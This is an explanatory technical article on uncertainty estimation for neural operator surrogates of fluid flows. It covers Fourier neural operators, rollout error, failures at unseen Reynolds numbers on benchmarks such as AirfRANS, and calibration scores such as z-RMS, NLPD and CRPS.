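# Uncertainty estimates for neural operator surrogates of fluid flows, and how they behave at unseen Reynolds numbers

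## What does a neural operator predict about a flow, and what does it leave out?

Computational fluid dynamics calculates how liquids and gases move by solving their equations of motion on a computer. Engineers use it to shape cars and aircraft, and a single calculation can occupy a large machine for hours. A surrogate is a fast model trained on examples from such a solver to reproduce its output. A neural operator is a surrogate built from a neural network that takes a whole function as input, such as the shape of a wing or the initial state of the flow, and outputs another function, typically the velocity and pressure at every point. It returns only this field, with no estimate of its error. Uncertainty estimation methods add an estimate of how wrong the field may be, and their hardest test is a flow unlike those in the training data.

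### The equations and the Reynolds number

A fluid of constant density follows the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −(1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²u + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure, ρ the density, ν the kinematic viscosity (the fluid's internal friction divided by its density) and f any outside force per unit mass. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, with the parcel's acceleration on the left and the sum of the effects of pressure, friction with neighbouring fluid and the outside force on the right. The second equation conserves volume by requiring that as much fluid leaves any small region as enters it.

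In a flow with typical speed U past an object of size L, the term (u · ∇)u has a magnitude of about U²/L, and the viscous term about νU/L². Their ratio is the Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν. If we measure speeds in units of U and lengths in units of L, Re is the only parameter left in the equations when no outside force acts, so a wind-tunnel model and a full-size wing at the same Reynolds number have the same flow at different scales.

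Changing the Reynolds number can change the type of flow. In *Breakeven complexity*, Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026) simulated flow past groups of rectangles. The flow was steady between Re 10 and 40, and shed regular rows of vortices between Re 90 and 160. For the benchmark *TurtLES*, Platenburg, Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues (2026) simulated cylinder wakes at Re 1,000 to 3,900. These wakes are turbulent, with a chaotic mixture of eddies of many sizes.

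Turbulence makes solvers slow because the smallest eddies shrink as Re rises, and the grid spacing has to shrink with them. Direct numerical simulation computes every eddy. *A formal log(Re)-cost framework for the engineering turbulence problem* (Li, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computation this requires grows as Re to the power 2.91, so ten times the Reynolds number takes about 800 times as much computation. Large-eddy simulation computes the large eddies and models the effect of the small ones, which lowers the exponent only to 2.72, or to 1.14 with a further model for the flow near walls. Reynolds-averaged (RANS) models compute only the mean flow and model all of the turbulence, and their computation grows with the logarithm of Re.

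RANS is less accurate where the flow separates from a surface, but industry relies on it because it takes relatively little computation. Even so, a large RANS calculation may take thousands of iterations over millions of unknowns (*Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations of Wing and Aircraft*, 2026), and designers repeat it for shapes and conditions that differ only slightly. For a racing car, *Faster by Design* (2026) puts one high-fidelity evaluation at tens of thousands of core-hours. Surrogates are meant to take over these repeated, similar calculations.

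### From input function to flow field

A solver maps an input function a (an initial state, a geometry, a viscosity field) to a solution u. Operator learning trains a network to approximate that map, using pairs of inputs and solutions that usually come from the solver. An ordinary network takes and returns lists of numbers of fixed length, so it works on only one grid. A neural operator treats the numbers as samples of a continuous function, so the same weights can be used on several grids.

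The best-known design is the Fourier neural operator (FNO). A small network first turns the input values at each point into a longer list of features, v(x). Several Fourier layers then transform these features in turn, and a last small network converts the result into physical quantities. Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar (2025), in *Fourier Neural Operators Explained*, describe the layer in detail. It works as follows:

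1. A Fourier transform rewrites each feature as a sum of waves, from long to short.
2. The layer keeps the longest waves (the lowest modes, up to a cutoff K) and drops the rest.
3. For each remaining wave k, a matrix of learned complex weights, R(k), mixes the features with one another.
4. The inverse transform turns the waves back into values at points.
5. A local path, a learned linear map W that acts on each point separately, adds its own result, and a nonlinear function σ acts on the sum.

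In symbols, with F for the Fourier transform:

new v(x) = σ( W v(x) + F⁻¹[ R(k) · F[v](k) ](x) )

Because a wave extends over the whole domain, one layer lets every point influence every other. Because of the cutoff, fine structure such as thin boundary layers and small eddies has to come from the local path and the nonlinear function. With too few modes, the predictions are overly smooth.

DeepONet, another common design, uses two networks. The "trunk" network produces basis functions tₖ(x), and the "branch" network computes their coefficients bₖ(a) from the input a. The prediction is the sum of bₖ(a) tₖ(x) over k. Transolver belongs to a third family, which uses attention to compute each output as a weighted mixture of features from elsewhere in the field, with weights that depend on the data. This approach suits irregular meshes.

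### Error, and how it grows with time

The usual measure of error for all these models is the relative L2 error,

‖û − u‖₂ / ‖u‖₂

where û is the predicted field, u the solver's field, and ‖·‖₂ the square root of the sum of squares over all points. A value of 0.02, or 2%, means that the error field is one-fiftieth the size of the true field.

Relative L2 error can make a model look more accurate than it is. If a field consists of a large constant background with small variations on top, as pressure often does, the background inflates the denominator. On the cylinder wakes, Platenburg and colleagues measured a relative L2 error of 10.8% for Transolver++, a successor of Transolver, when it predicted a single frame. They also divided the error by the field's variation around its spatial mean. Predicting the mean everywhere scores 1 on this measure, and Transolver++ did slightly worse, scoring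 1.06.

For flows that change in time, most operators predict one short step, and the user feeds each output back in as the next input, a process called a rollout. Networks normally train on exact solver states, but in a rollout they receive their own imperfect predictions, so errors compound. In the same benchmark, a model called UPT scored 0.089 on a single frame by the variation-based measure, and 5.12 over the last hundred or so steps of a 400-step rollout. The most stable model, CALM-PDE, went from 0.073 to 0.79. A rollout can therefore move a surrogate's inputs away from its training data even at a Reynolds number that the training covered.

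### How much faster?

On those wakes, with 3 to 11 million points per frame, the solver took 13,160 GPU-seconds for one trajectory and the four surrogates took between 835 and 4,097, making them roughly 3 to 16 times faster. Even this comparison favors the surrogates, since the solver ran at full resolution and a coarser run might have matched their errors in less time. Duruisseaux and colleagues give a typical speedup of 100 to 1,000,000 times.

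Much of the variation in these figures comes from the choice of solver used for comparison. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined 76 articles that reported beating a standard solver on a fluid-related equation, and judged that 79% had used a weak baseline. The baseline was either an inefficient method or a solver that was slower because it was far more accurate than the surrogate. When they repeated the FNO comparison with a better-chosen solver, the speedup fell from a thousandfold to about sevenfold. On problems that need little computation, a surrogate may be no faster at all. *Solver-as-Teacher* (2026) found a lightweight solver 36 times faster than the surrogate on the two-dimensional Burgers equation, a simple relative of Navier–Stokes, but the surrogate three times faster on the most computationally demanding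 problem, which used a three-dimensional grid. Speedups can be large when the reference calculation is very demanding. In *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (2026), a surrogate for a hypersonic vehicle reconstructed the full flow field some 300 times faster than a 20-hour run on 1,024 cores, though again the comparison is with a fully converged solution.

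Training also costs money. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many runs a surrogate needs to recover the cost of its data and training. They divided that cost by the saving per run over a solver coarsened until its error equalled the surrogate's. The surrogates needed hundreds of thousands of runs on simple periodic problems and typically a few thousand on the obstacle flows. For the obstacle flows, this number fell as the Reynolds number rose, while the surrogates' error went up. The surrogate therefore saves the most money on the flows it predicts worst, where users most need to know the size of the error.

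### One field and no error bar

Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise an average such as

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖G_θ(aᵢ) − uᵢ‖²

over N training pairs, where G_θ(aᵢ) is the network's prediction for input aᵢ. Each term compares a prediction with a known solution. In use there is no known solution, and the trained network is a fixed function that turns any input of the right format into a field. NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, a documentation page for the company's surrogate-modelling library, gives the example of a network trained on one style of car body and then applied to another: the pressure field looks plausible, the error is much larger, and nothing in the output shows it. The user of a solver can at least refine the mesh and see whether the answer moves. A surrogate offers no equivalent dial.

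A confidence signal has to come with each prediction and vary with it, so average test error cannot serve as one. Zou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty quantification and stability of neural operators for prediction of three-dimensional turbulence*, report uncertainty as the mean and standard deviation of a model's errors over a set of test samples. These statistics are a useful record of how the model performs on one kind of flow, here forced turbulence in a periodic box, but computing them requires the true solutions, and they are the same for every new prediction. Even a perfect confidence signal would normally describe only how far a prediction is from the solver's result, not from the real flow, because the surrogate inherits the solver's errors.

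### Three sources of error

Machine learning usually splits uncertainty in two. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or training, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data themselves, and more data would not. The total variance at a point is then the sum of an epistemic part and a noise part, and a common way to obtain the noise part is to give the network a second output, s², next to its prediction m, and to minimise

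(u − m)² / (2s²) + ½ ln s²

This loss is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian probability density, without the constant. If s² is fixed, minimizing it is the same as minimizing squared error, which is why the usual loss gives no error bar. If s² can vary, the loss is lowest when s² equals the average of (u − m)² over the points that the network treats alike.

The formula contains only the size of the error, and that error need not come from noise. Steady RANS data typically have no noise, because repeating a simulation with the same geometry and flow condition gives the same field. NVIDIA concludes that on such data the "noise" term measures model discrepancy, the error that remains because the model cannot represent the true solution. It traces this idea to the Bayesian calibration of computer models. DeepONet can have this kind of error because its output is always a combination of its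 trunk functions. If the true pressure field is not such a combination, some error remains however many noise-free simulations the training set contains, and s² grows to account for it.

A user who reads the uncertainty term as aleatoric will accept it as irreducible, even though a larger or different model could shrink it. The term is also not guaranteed to be accurate at a new Reynolds number, because the network fitted it to its errors on the training data. Some flow data do contain real noise, including data from experiments, from stochastic solvers, and from averaging an unsteady flow over too short a time. For these data, reading the term as aleatoric is correct, and the same formula applies unchanged.

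Zou and colleagues count the choice of architecture as a source of epistemic uncertainty, whereas NVIDIA uses the term only for uncertainty that more training data can reduce. The narrower definition is more practical because it separates a problem that needs more simulations from one that needs a better model.

### Four things to be confident about

A user can ask for confidence at four scopes, which NVIDIA distinguishes because they need different tools:

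| Scope | Question | Example | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Can the model handle this case at all? | A Reynolds number outside the training range | A score, available before the prediction |
| Whole prediction | Is the field as a whole trustworthy? | One car body among many candidates | One score for the case |
| Region | Which parts of the field are doubtful? | The wake, as against the flow upstream | A standard deviation at every point |
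| Derived quantity | How wide is the interval on the reported number? | The drag coefficient | An interval |

An answer at one scope may not hold at another. A score averaged over the whole field can look good even when the prediction is badly wrong in the wake, because most of the points may lie in undisturbed flow.

A map of standard deviations is not enough to find the uncertainty in a derived number such as drag. Drag is an integral of pressure and friction over the surface, so its uncertainty also depends on how the errors at different points vary together. In the simplest case, the derived number is an average over n surface points that each have standard deviation s. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the average has standard deviation s/√n. If they all rise and fall together, the standard deviation stays at s. With 10,000 points, the two results differ by a factor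 of 100. Errors in a smooth predicted field are seldom independent between neighbouring points, so s/√n is usually too small. Where a method can produce several complete candidate fields, it is safer to compute the drag of each and take the spread of the results.

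## What happens at a Reynolds number the surrogate was not trained on?

A surrogate run at ten times the Reynolds number (Re) of its training data still returns a flow field, but the flow changes with Re in ways that the training data do not contain. In tests on two-dimensional flows, the error typically rises from a few per cent to 30% or more, and the training error is a poor predictor of the size of the rise.

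### How the flow changes as Re rises

In three-dimensional turbulence, large eddies break up into smaller ones and pass on their energy, until the eddies are so small that viscosity turns the energy into heat. The energy arrives at a rate of about ε = U³/L per unit of mass. The only length that can be built from ε and the viscosity ν is

η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4)

This is the Kolmogorov length, roughly the size of the smallest eddies. Substituting ε gives η/L ≈ Re^(−3/4), so a tenfold rise in Re makes the smallest eddies about 5.6 (10^0.75) times smaller. A three-dimensional grid fine enough to resolve them needs about 180 times as many points.

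Many surrogate tests use two-dimensional flow, where the smallest structures shrink more slowly as the Reynolds number rises. In two dimensions, enstrophy, essentially the mean square of the vorticity (the local rate of spin of the fluid), passes down to small scales at a rate of about β = (U/L)³. The smallest structures have a length of about η = (ν³/β)^(1/6), so η/L ≈ Re^(−1/2), and a tenfold rise in Reynolds number shrinks them by a factor of only 3.2. In this respect, a tenfold step is an easier test for a surrogate in two dimensions than in three.

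Boundary layers, the thin regions next to a wall where the fluid slows to a stop, get thinner as the Reynolds number rises. In a smooth (laminar) layer of thickness δ, the inertial term U²/L balances the viscous term νU/δ², so δ/L ≈ Re^(−1/2) and a tenfold rise in Re makes the layer 3.2 times thinner. A turbulent layer thins more slowly, roughly as Re^(−1/5), so the same rise makes it 1.6 times thinner. Drag depends on the flow in these layers, even though they fill very little of the domain.

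Other changes are abrupt. The wake behind a circular cylinder is steady up to a Reynolds number of about 47. Above that, the cylinder sheds vortices from alternate sides and the force on it oscillates. Near 190 the wake becomes three-dimensional, and at a few hundred thousand the boundary layer becomes turbulent before it separates from the surface, which sharply reduces the drag coefficient. A surrogate trained only on steady wakes, however many, has no example of an oscillating one.

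### Why learned modes and rollouts both suffer

The weights of a Fourier neural operator depend on the viscosity of the flows it was trained on. In a periodic box of side 1, viscosity alone multiplies the amplitude of wave number k by

exp(−ν (2πk)² Δt)

over a time Δt. With ν = 0.001 and one time unit between frames, wave 12 keeps 0.3% of its amplitude. With ν = 0.0001, a tenfold rise in Re, it keeps 57%. The nonlinear term also feeds energy into these waves, so real amplitudes behave less tidily, but the direction is clear. An FNO trained at the higher viscosity has weights for wave 12 that suit a wave that all but dies between frames, and it applies the same weights at the lower viscosity.

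The waves above the cutoff come from the local path and the nonlinear function, which were trained on the same flows. Raising the cutoff does not solve this problem. If the short waves carry almost no energy at the training Re, the data hardly determine the extra weights.

A rollout then compounds the error. Suppose each step adds a fresh error d and multiplies the error already present by a factor g. After T steps the total is

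d (g^T − 1)/(g − 1)

If each step adds an error of d = 1% and multiplies the existing error by g, the total error after ten steps is 16% for g = 1.1 and 43% for g = 1.3. A higher Re tends to raise both d and g, because the surrogate is less accurate at each step and lower viscosity damps disturbances less.

### A tenfold step on the standard benchmark

Shi (2026), in *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers*, measured the effect of an unseen Reynolds number on the forced two-dimensional benchmark that the FNO's developers introduced, in which a fixed force drives a flow on a periodic 64 × 64 grid. The models trained only on 4,000 simulations at Re 1,000. In each of 500 test simulations at Re 10,000, they received ten frames and predicted the next ten by rollout. Their input was the vorticity frames alone, without the viscosity.

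Shi compared them with methods that have no learned dynamics. Persistence repeats the last known frame. Copying finds the stored training frame most like the current one and returns the frame that followed it. ConvAE-Relay compresses each frame to 64 numbers, uses these to find the closest stored frame, and adds the change that followed that stored frame to the current one. A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the field in stages and then enlarges it again, with skip connections that carry fine detail from the shrinking stages to the enlarging ones.

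| Method | Error at Re 1,000 | Error at Re 10,000 | Error at Re 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | – | 61.08% | 64.93% |
| Local convolutional network, no skip connections | 1.32% | 48.84% | – |
| FNO | 1.11% | 46.68% | 63.08% |
| Copying the nearest stored frame | – | 41.01% | – |
| ConvAE-Relay | – | 38.34% | 65.65% |
| U-Net | 3.00% | 34.72% | 58.85% |

The FNO had the lowest error at the Reynolds number it was trained on, but at ten times that value it did worse than looking up an old frame. Two variants, one with a factorised Fourier layer and one with an extra loss term for consistency across scales, scored 47.49% and 46.65%. At Re 100,000, even the U-Net was only six percentage points better than assuming nothing moves.

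The FNO's fields were visibly smoother than the true ones, as expected from the damping argument. But lost amplitude cannot be the main cause of the error, because when Shi multiplied the FNO's output by the best possible constant, chosen with knowledge of the true field, the error fell only to 46.41%. After ten steps, all the methods had higher relative errors in the long waves than in the short ones. The large structures were wrong, as one would expect when errors at small scales affect the large-scale motion over several steps.

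Shi estimated how much of ConvAE-Relay's error came from drift, the gradual departure of a rollout from the true flow. When the search for the closest stored frame started from the true state at each step instead of the predicted one, the error fell from 38.34% to 26.49%. Drift therefore accounts for about 12 percentage points, just under a third of the total. With the search starting from the true state, the changes borrowed from Re 1,000 pointed in roughly the right direction, and their cosine similarity to the true changes was about 0.84 at every step. In an ordinary rollout, the similarity fell from 0.84 to −0.07 by the tenth step. The borrowed changes were also too weak, averaging 41% of the true size. Correcting their size at every step still left an error of 23.32%, which must come from the change of Reynolds number itself or from the limits of the stored data. The errors of the FNO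 and the U-Net may divide differently among these causes.

### Validation error gave no warning

Developers normally judge a surrogate by its validation error, measured on held-out simulations of the same kind as the training data. Shi trained one U-Net for 10 epochs (passes through the data) and then for 50. Its validation error, at Re 1,000, fell from 3.32% to 1.47%, but its error at Re 10,000 stayed at 33.86%. Of the three networks, the FNO had the lowest validation error, followed by the local convolutional network, but these two performed worst of the learned models at Re 10,000.

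The saturation result comes from a single random seed. The comparison between networks is not controlled, because the U-Net had 7.8 million parameters and the FNO had 466,000, and Shi did not tune either exhaustively. All the models were trained at a single Reynolds number, so they could not learn how the flow depends on it.

However, later results from other models agree with the point about validation error. *PDE-JEPA* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on two sets of Navier–Stokes flows, Vorticity and HeterNS, with test viscosities inside and outside the training distribution. All figures are relative L2 errors over the whole rollout.

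| Model | Vorticity, in distribution | Vorticity, unseen viscosity | HeterNS, in distribution | HeterNS, unseen viscosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDE-JEPA | 0.035 | 0.288 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| LNS | 0.059 | 0.481 | 0.025 | 0.610 |
| Poseidon-T | 0.068 | 0.665 | 0.101 | 0.560 |
| UniSolver | 0.095 | 0.923 | 0.010 | 0.037 |
| Zebra | 0.119 | 0.320 | – | – |
| ENMA | 0.232 | 0.467 | 0.014 | 1.501 |

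Zebra and ENMA had the largest in-distribution errors on Vorticity but the smallest errors at unseen viscosity, excluding PDE-JEPA from both comparisons. ENMA and UniSolver had similar in-distribution errors on HeterNS, 1.4% and 1.0%, but at unseen viscosity UniSolver's error was 3.7% and ENMA's was 150%, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere.

### Above Re 4,000, with the equations as teacher

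One response is to train on the governing equations over a range of Reynolds numbers. *Modeling Fluid Dynamics with Physics Pre-trained Operator Learning* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model called OmniFluids. Pre-training uses no simulation data, and the loss is the residual left when the predicted field is put into the Navier–Stokes equations. In two dimensions, training covered Re 500 to 2,500, and a small routing network sets the operator's weights from the value of Re. A separate network then learns to reproduce the operator's predictions on a coarser 128 × 128 grid with larger time steps.

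The paper's supplement reports tests of this second network at much higher Reynolds numbers, first with no training data from the new flow ("zero-shot") and then after further training on ten simulations of it. The errors are relative L2 errors in vorticity, averaged over a ten-step rollout.

| Re | Multiple of the highest training Re | Zero-shot error | Error after ten simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
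| 8,000 | 3.2 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 12,000 | 4.8 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 16,000 | 6.4 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

The zero-shot predictions got the large-scale arrangement of the flow right, but the vortex cores were distorted and the fine structure was either smeared out or full of spurious noise. Training on ten simulations removed about a third of the error, and the remaining error still grew with Re. Generating the simulations and training on them is quick in two dimensions, taking about 13 minutes at Re 4,000. But the user must already doubt the zero-shot prediction to know that this adaptation is needed.

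The results labeled out of distribution in the main text, at Re 4,000 in two dimensions and Re 3,000 in three, were obtained after fine-tuning the model on ten and four simulations, respectively, at those Reynolds numbers. They are evidence that the model adapts quickly, but they don't test whether it can extrapolate to a Reynolds number without data from it.

Zhang, Meng and their co-authors also tested a stronger driving force at Re 4,000. As the force rose from 0.2 to 0.5 in simulation units, the zero-shot error rose from 0.27 to 0.44, about the same range as when Re rose from 8,000 to 20,000. These simulations define Re as 1/ν, so it stayed at 4,000 throughout. But a stronger force drives a faster flow, which raises the ratio of inertial to viscous effects even though the stated Re does not change. Checking whether Re lies within the training range is a sensible first step, but it would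 not distinguish these cases.

Flow at Re 10,000 is harder for any model to predict than flow at Re 1,000, but most of Shi's 46.68% error seems to come from training at the wrong Reynolds number. The same supplement reprints the original FNO results, in which a two-dimensional FNO trained directly at the lower viscosity reached an error of 15.6% with 1,000 simulations and 8.3% with 10,000, over a longer time window than Shi's.

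### When only the scale changes

An unfamiliar Reynolds number can defeat a surrogate even when the flow has no new structure. Saberi, França and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Modes and Data-Efficient Remedies for Transformer-Based Prediction of Viscoplastic Flows*, studied a Bingham fluid, which behaves like toothpaste: it moves as a solid plug until the stress exceeds a threshold, and flows beyond that. They pushed it along a straight channel at Reynolds numbers from 0.01 to 1, far below turbulence. The steady solution has the exact form

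u(y) = Re · g(y; Bi/Re)

where y is the position across the channel, g is a function that gives the shape of the profile, and Bi is the Bingham number, which measures the strength of the threshold. At fixed Bi/Re, changing the Reynolds number multiplies the velocity by a constant and does nothing else.

The surrogate, a transformer called RheOFormer, predicts the flow's final steady state from five early snapshots. Its most accurate configuration had a mean error of about 1% within the training range. When Saberi and colleagues trained that configuration only on Re 0.01 to 0.1, its error was around 20% in a typical case at Re 0.25, and above 35% at Re 0.75 and 1.0 for every Bingham number. The predicted velocity levelled off at about 0.45, far below the true peaks, because the training cases contained no velocities much higher than that. When they trained it on Re 0.1 to 1 instead, its error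 in a typical case was about 4% at Re 0.075 and close to 50% at Re 0.01. Over short distances, extrapolation worked better downward than upward because the high-Re training cases with a strong plug already included some slow flows.

Adding 12 simulations, three at each of the four missing Reynolds numbers, cut the mean error more than tenfold, but the model was then interpolating rather than extrapolating. Saberi and colleagues deliberately left the velocities unscaled to study this failure. A developer who knew the scaling law could remove most of the failure by dividing the velocities by Re. In turbulent flow, no such division makes the fields alike, because new small eddies appear as Re rises. Saberi and colleagues did test one change in flow structure by training on weak plugs and predicting strong ones. The model could not reproduce the flat plug, and errors at the most extreme Bingham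 number reached 25–45% at Re 0.5 to 1 and were far larger at Re 0.01.

### Where extrapolation has worked

The best result at unseen viscosity in the comparison above belongs to PDE-JEPA, whose error on HeterNS rose only from 0.9% to 1.1%. The model compresses the flow to a list of numbers q and advances it in time with

dq/dt = C(q) + r(ν) D(q)

where C and D are learned networks and r(ν) is a rescaled viscosity. This copies the form of the Navier–Stokes equations, in which viscosity multiplies a single term. An ordinary network can combine the viscosity with the flow in any way that fits the training data, and most of those ways go wrong beyond it. On the Vorticity flows, the structured form brought the error at unseen viscosity down from 0.397 to 0.288, while the in-distribution error fell only from 0.040 to 0.034.

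Even so, an error of 0.288 is eight times the in-distribution error, although the model and the kind of shift are the same as in the success on HeterNS. A likely reason is that the formula extrapolates in ν but not in q. At lower viscosity the flow develops finer structure than the training data contained, and nothing constrains the outputs of C and D for that structure. PDE-JEPA's success on HeterNS also did not extend to an unseen driving force, where its error was 10.3%.

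Another approach keeps a numerical solver inside the network. *LaPON* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds the discretised Navier–Stokes equations into its architecture and uses learned operators only to correct the errors of a coarse grid. It was trained mainly on turbulence at a Taylor-scale Reynolds number of 418. The Taylor scale is an intermediate eddy size, so Reynolds numbers based on it are much lower than those based on the size of the box. With a grid eight times coarser and time steps eight times longer than the reference simulation, the model's vorticity kept a correlation above 0.98 with the true field. The model also generalised to turbulence with different forcing without retraining, and scored about twice as well on unseen flows as two purely learned baselines.

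Such a design should extrapolate further in Re because the Reynolds number enters as a coefficient in the equations, so that part of the model responds correctly to any value. The learned correction makes up for eddies smaller than the grid spacing. How much the grid misses depends on Re, so the correction can fail at a high enough value even though the equations are exact. Viknesh and Arzani (2025), in *Differentiable Autoencoding Neural Operator for Interpretable and Integrable Latent Space Modeling*, also put a solver inside a network, on a coarse internal grid, and reconstructed flows past a cylinder and through arteries. They found that accuracy depended heavily on how closely the embedded equation matched the true physics. Accurate reconstruction does not by itself show that the model extrapolates in Re.

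Training on the equations also brings a modest gain beyond the training range. Zhang, Meng and their co-authors pre-trained a second copy of the OmniFluids network on 2,000 ordinary simulations from the same range of Re, then fine-tuned both versions on the same ten target simulations. At Re 2,000, inside the training range, both had an error of about 0.097. At Re 4,000, which is 1.6 times the highest training Re, the version trained on the equations had an error of 0.132 and the other 0.154.

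### AirfRANS, a standard test with a Reynolds split

AirfRANS, which Bonnet, Mazari and colleagues released in 2022, is the most widely used public test for a change of Reynolds number in aerodynamics. It contains 1,000 steady RANS simulations of air moving past two-dimensional airfoils (wing sections) from the NACA four- and five-digit families. Reynolds numbers run from 2 to 6 million and angles of attack from −5° to 15°. A surrogate receives the airfoil shape and the inflow and predicts velocity, pressure and turbulent viscosity around the airfoil. The benchmark also scores the drag and lift computed from the prediction, including whether they rank the airfoils correctly.

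One of the four tasks in the AirfRANS airfoil dataset tests models at unseen Reynolds numbers. Models train on simulations at Reynolds numbers between 3 and 5 million and are tested on those from 2 to 3 million and from 5 to 6 million. Researchers have since also used this split to test confidence signals, including NeuroForge, which draws on the governing equations.

The shift is small next to Shi's tenfold step. When Re rises from 5 to 6 million, a turbulent boundary layer thins by about 4% and its innermost, viscous part by about 15%, but the flow does not change type. The airfoils all have the same length and the air has the same viscosity, so Re varies only through the inflow speed. At 6 million the speed is 20% higher than anything in training, and the pressure differences, which grow with the square of the speed, are 44% higher. A surrogate that works in metres per second and pascals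 has the same kind of scale problem as RheOFormer, and dividing velocities by the inflow speed and pressures by its square removes most of it. A good score on the Reynolds task is therefore useful evidence for a modest change of flight speed, but weak evidence for a step from a wind-tunnel model to a full-size aircraft.

### A wrong field that looks right

A conventional solver often shows signs of failure, such as a diverging iteration, residuals that stop falling, or pressure that oscillates from one grid cell to the next. A surrogate gives no such sign, and because it was trained on realistic flows, its output outside the training range still tends to look realistic. RheOFormer's profiles at Re 1 were too slow, but a flow that slow is possible at a lower Reynolds number. An engineer used to treating smooth solutions as well resolved may even trust the FNO's fields more because they are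 smooth.

The OmniFluids tests show how little a glance at the field can reveal. For a predicted and a true vorticity field with means m̂ and m, standard deviations σ̂ and σ, and correlation ρ, the squared relative error is

[(m̂ − m)² + (σ̂ − σ)² + 2σ̂σ(1 − ρ)] / (mean square of the true field)

The first term measures error in the average, the second measures error in overall strength, and the third measures error in the position or shape of structures. When fine-tuning reduced the error at Re 4,000, 99.1% of the reduction came from the third term. The zero-shot prediction had about the right average and strength, but its vortices were in the wrong places. This is obvious when the prediction is compared with the true field, but without the true field, both the zero-shot and fine-tuned predictions look believable.

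Users seldom have the true field to compare with a prediction, and the danger of missing an error is greatest in design work. A search for the shape with the least drag examines thousands of candidates and keeps the one with the lowest predicted drag, which favours candidates whose drag the surrogate has underestimated. If the search can also vary the speed or size, it may move towards Reynolds numbers that the training data did not cover, where underestimates can be larger. The chosen design has a smooth pressure field and low predicted drag, but a user cannot tell from either whether it would really perform that well.

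## How is a confidence estimate judged?

A developer can judge a confidence estimate only on test cases that a solver has already computed, because the error is known only for those cases. Each point of such a case has a true value y, a prediction μ, a stated standard deviation σ and an error e = y − μ. Three properties of the estimate matter, and they are easy to confuse. Calibration means the errors are as large as σ implies. Error ranking means larger errors come with larger σ. Growth out of distribution means σ rises along with the error when the flow leaves the training data.

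In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (CAE stands for computer-aided engineering), Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) tested three methods on car aerodynamics, airfoils and car crashes. The best method depended on the dataset and the property they measured, so a good result on one property is weak evidence for the others.

### Calibration

The basic quantity is the standardised residual, z = e/σ, which is the error in units of the stated uncertainty. Its root mean square over N points is

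z-RMS = √( (1/N) Σ zᵢ² )

A z-RMS of 1 means that the errors have the stated size on average. A value of 4 means that they are four times the stated size, so the estimate is overconfident, and a value below 1 means that the error bars are too wide. If σ is 2 Pa everywhere, the z-RMS is 1 when the root mean square error is 2 Pa, though individual errors may be 0 or 5 Pa.

Coverage is the share of true values inside the stated interval. A Gaussian distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so

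coverage₉₅ = (1/N) × (number of points with |eᵢ| ≤ 1.96 σᵢ)

should be 0.95. Coverage counts a near miss and a wild miss alike, whereas z-RMS squares them. If 999 points are perfectly calibrated and one more has z = 40, z-RMS rises to 1.6 and coverage hardly moves.

Both measures are averages, and Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, warns that calibration on average does not make individual uncertainties reliable. Suppose that 90% of the points lie in calm flow, where the error bars are too wide (z-RMS 0.6), and 10% lie in the wake, where they are too narrow (z-RMS 2.6). If the errors are Gaussian, the whole field has a z-RMS of 1.0 and a coverage of 95%, which looks perfect, but coverage in the wake is only 55%.

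The remedy is to test subsets separately. One way is to sort the points into B groups of equal size by stated uncertainty and average the mismatch, as *Multi-Fidelity Training* does for models of atoms; the full title is *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026). The result is the expected normalised calibration error:

ENCE = (1/B) Σ |mean σ² − mean e²| / mean σ²

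with both means taken inside each group. If the wake in the example also has the largest σ, ten groups separate it from the rest, and the ENCE is about 1.15 instead of the ideal 0.

Sharpness is the mean of σ, in the units of the field. It does not measure quality on its own, since a model can have a small σ and still be wrong. Between two equally calibrated models, the sharper one is more useful because its narrower intervals rule out more values.

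### Scores for accuracy and uncertainty together

Some scores rate the prediction and its uncertainty in a single number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a score proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true distribution. Nobody can then improve the expected score by deliberately widening or narrowing the intervals. The logarithmic score is one example. Averaged over test points with Gaussian uncertainty, it is the negative log predictive density:

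NLPD = (1/N) Σ [ ½ ln(2πσᵢ²) + eᵢ²/(2σᵢ²) ]

This is the loss that trains a network to predict its own error bars, with the constant restored. The first term grows with σ and the second grows when errors exceed σ. The other common choice is the continuous ranked probability score,

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where F(x) is the stated probability that the value is at most x, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when the true value y is at most x and 0 otherwise. For a Gaussian this becomes

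CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

with φ and Φ the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. CRPS has the units of the field, and it shrinks to the absolute error |e| when σ goes to zero. Lower is better for both scores.

They respond very differently to a wrong σ. The table gives their expected values for Gaussian errors with root mean square r.

| Stated σ | NLPD above its minimum | CRPS |
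|---|---|---|
| 0 (no error bar) | infinite | 0.80 r |
| r/4 | 6.1 | 0.68 r |
| r | 0 | 0.56 r |
| 4r | 0.9 | 1.03 r |

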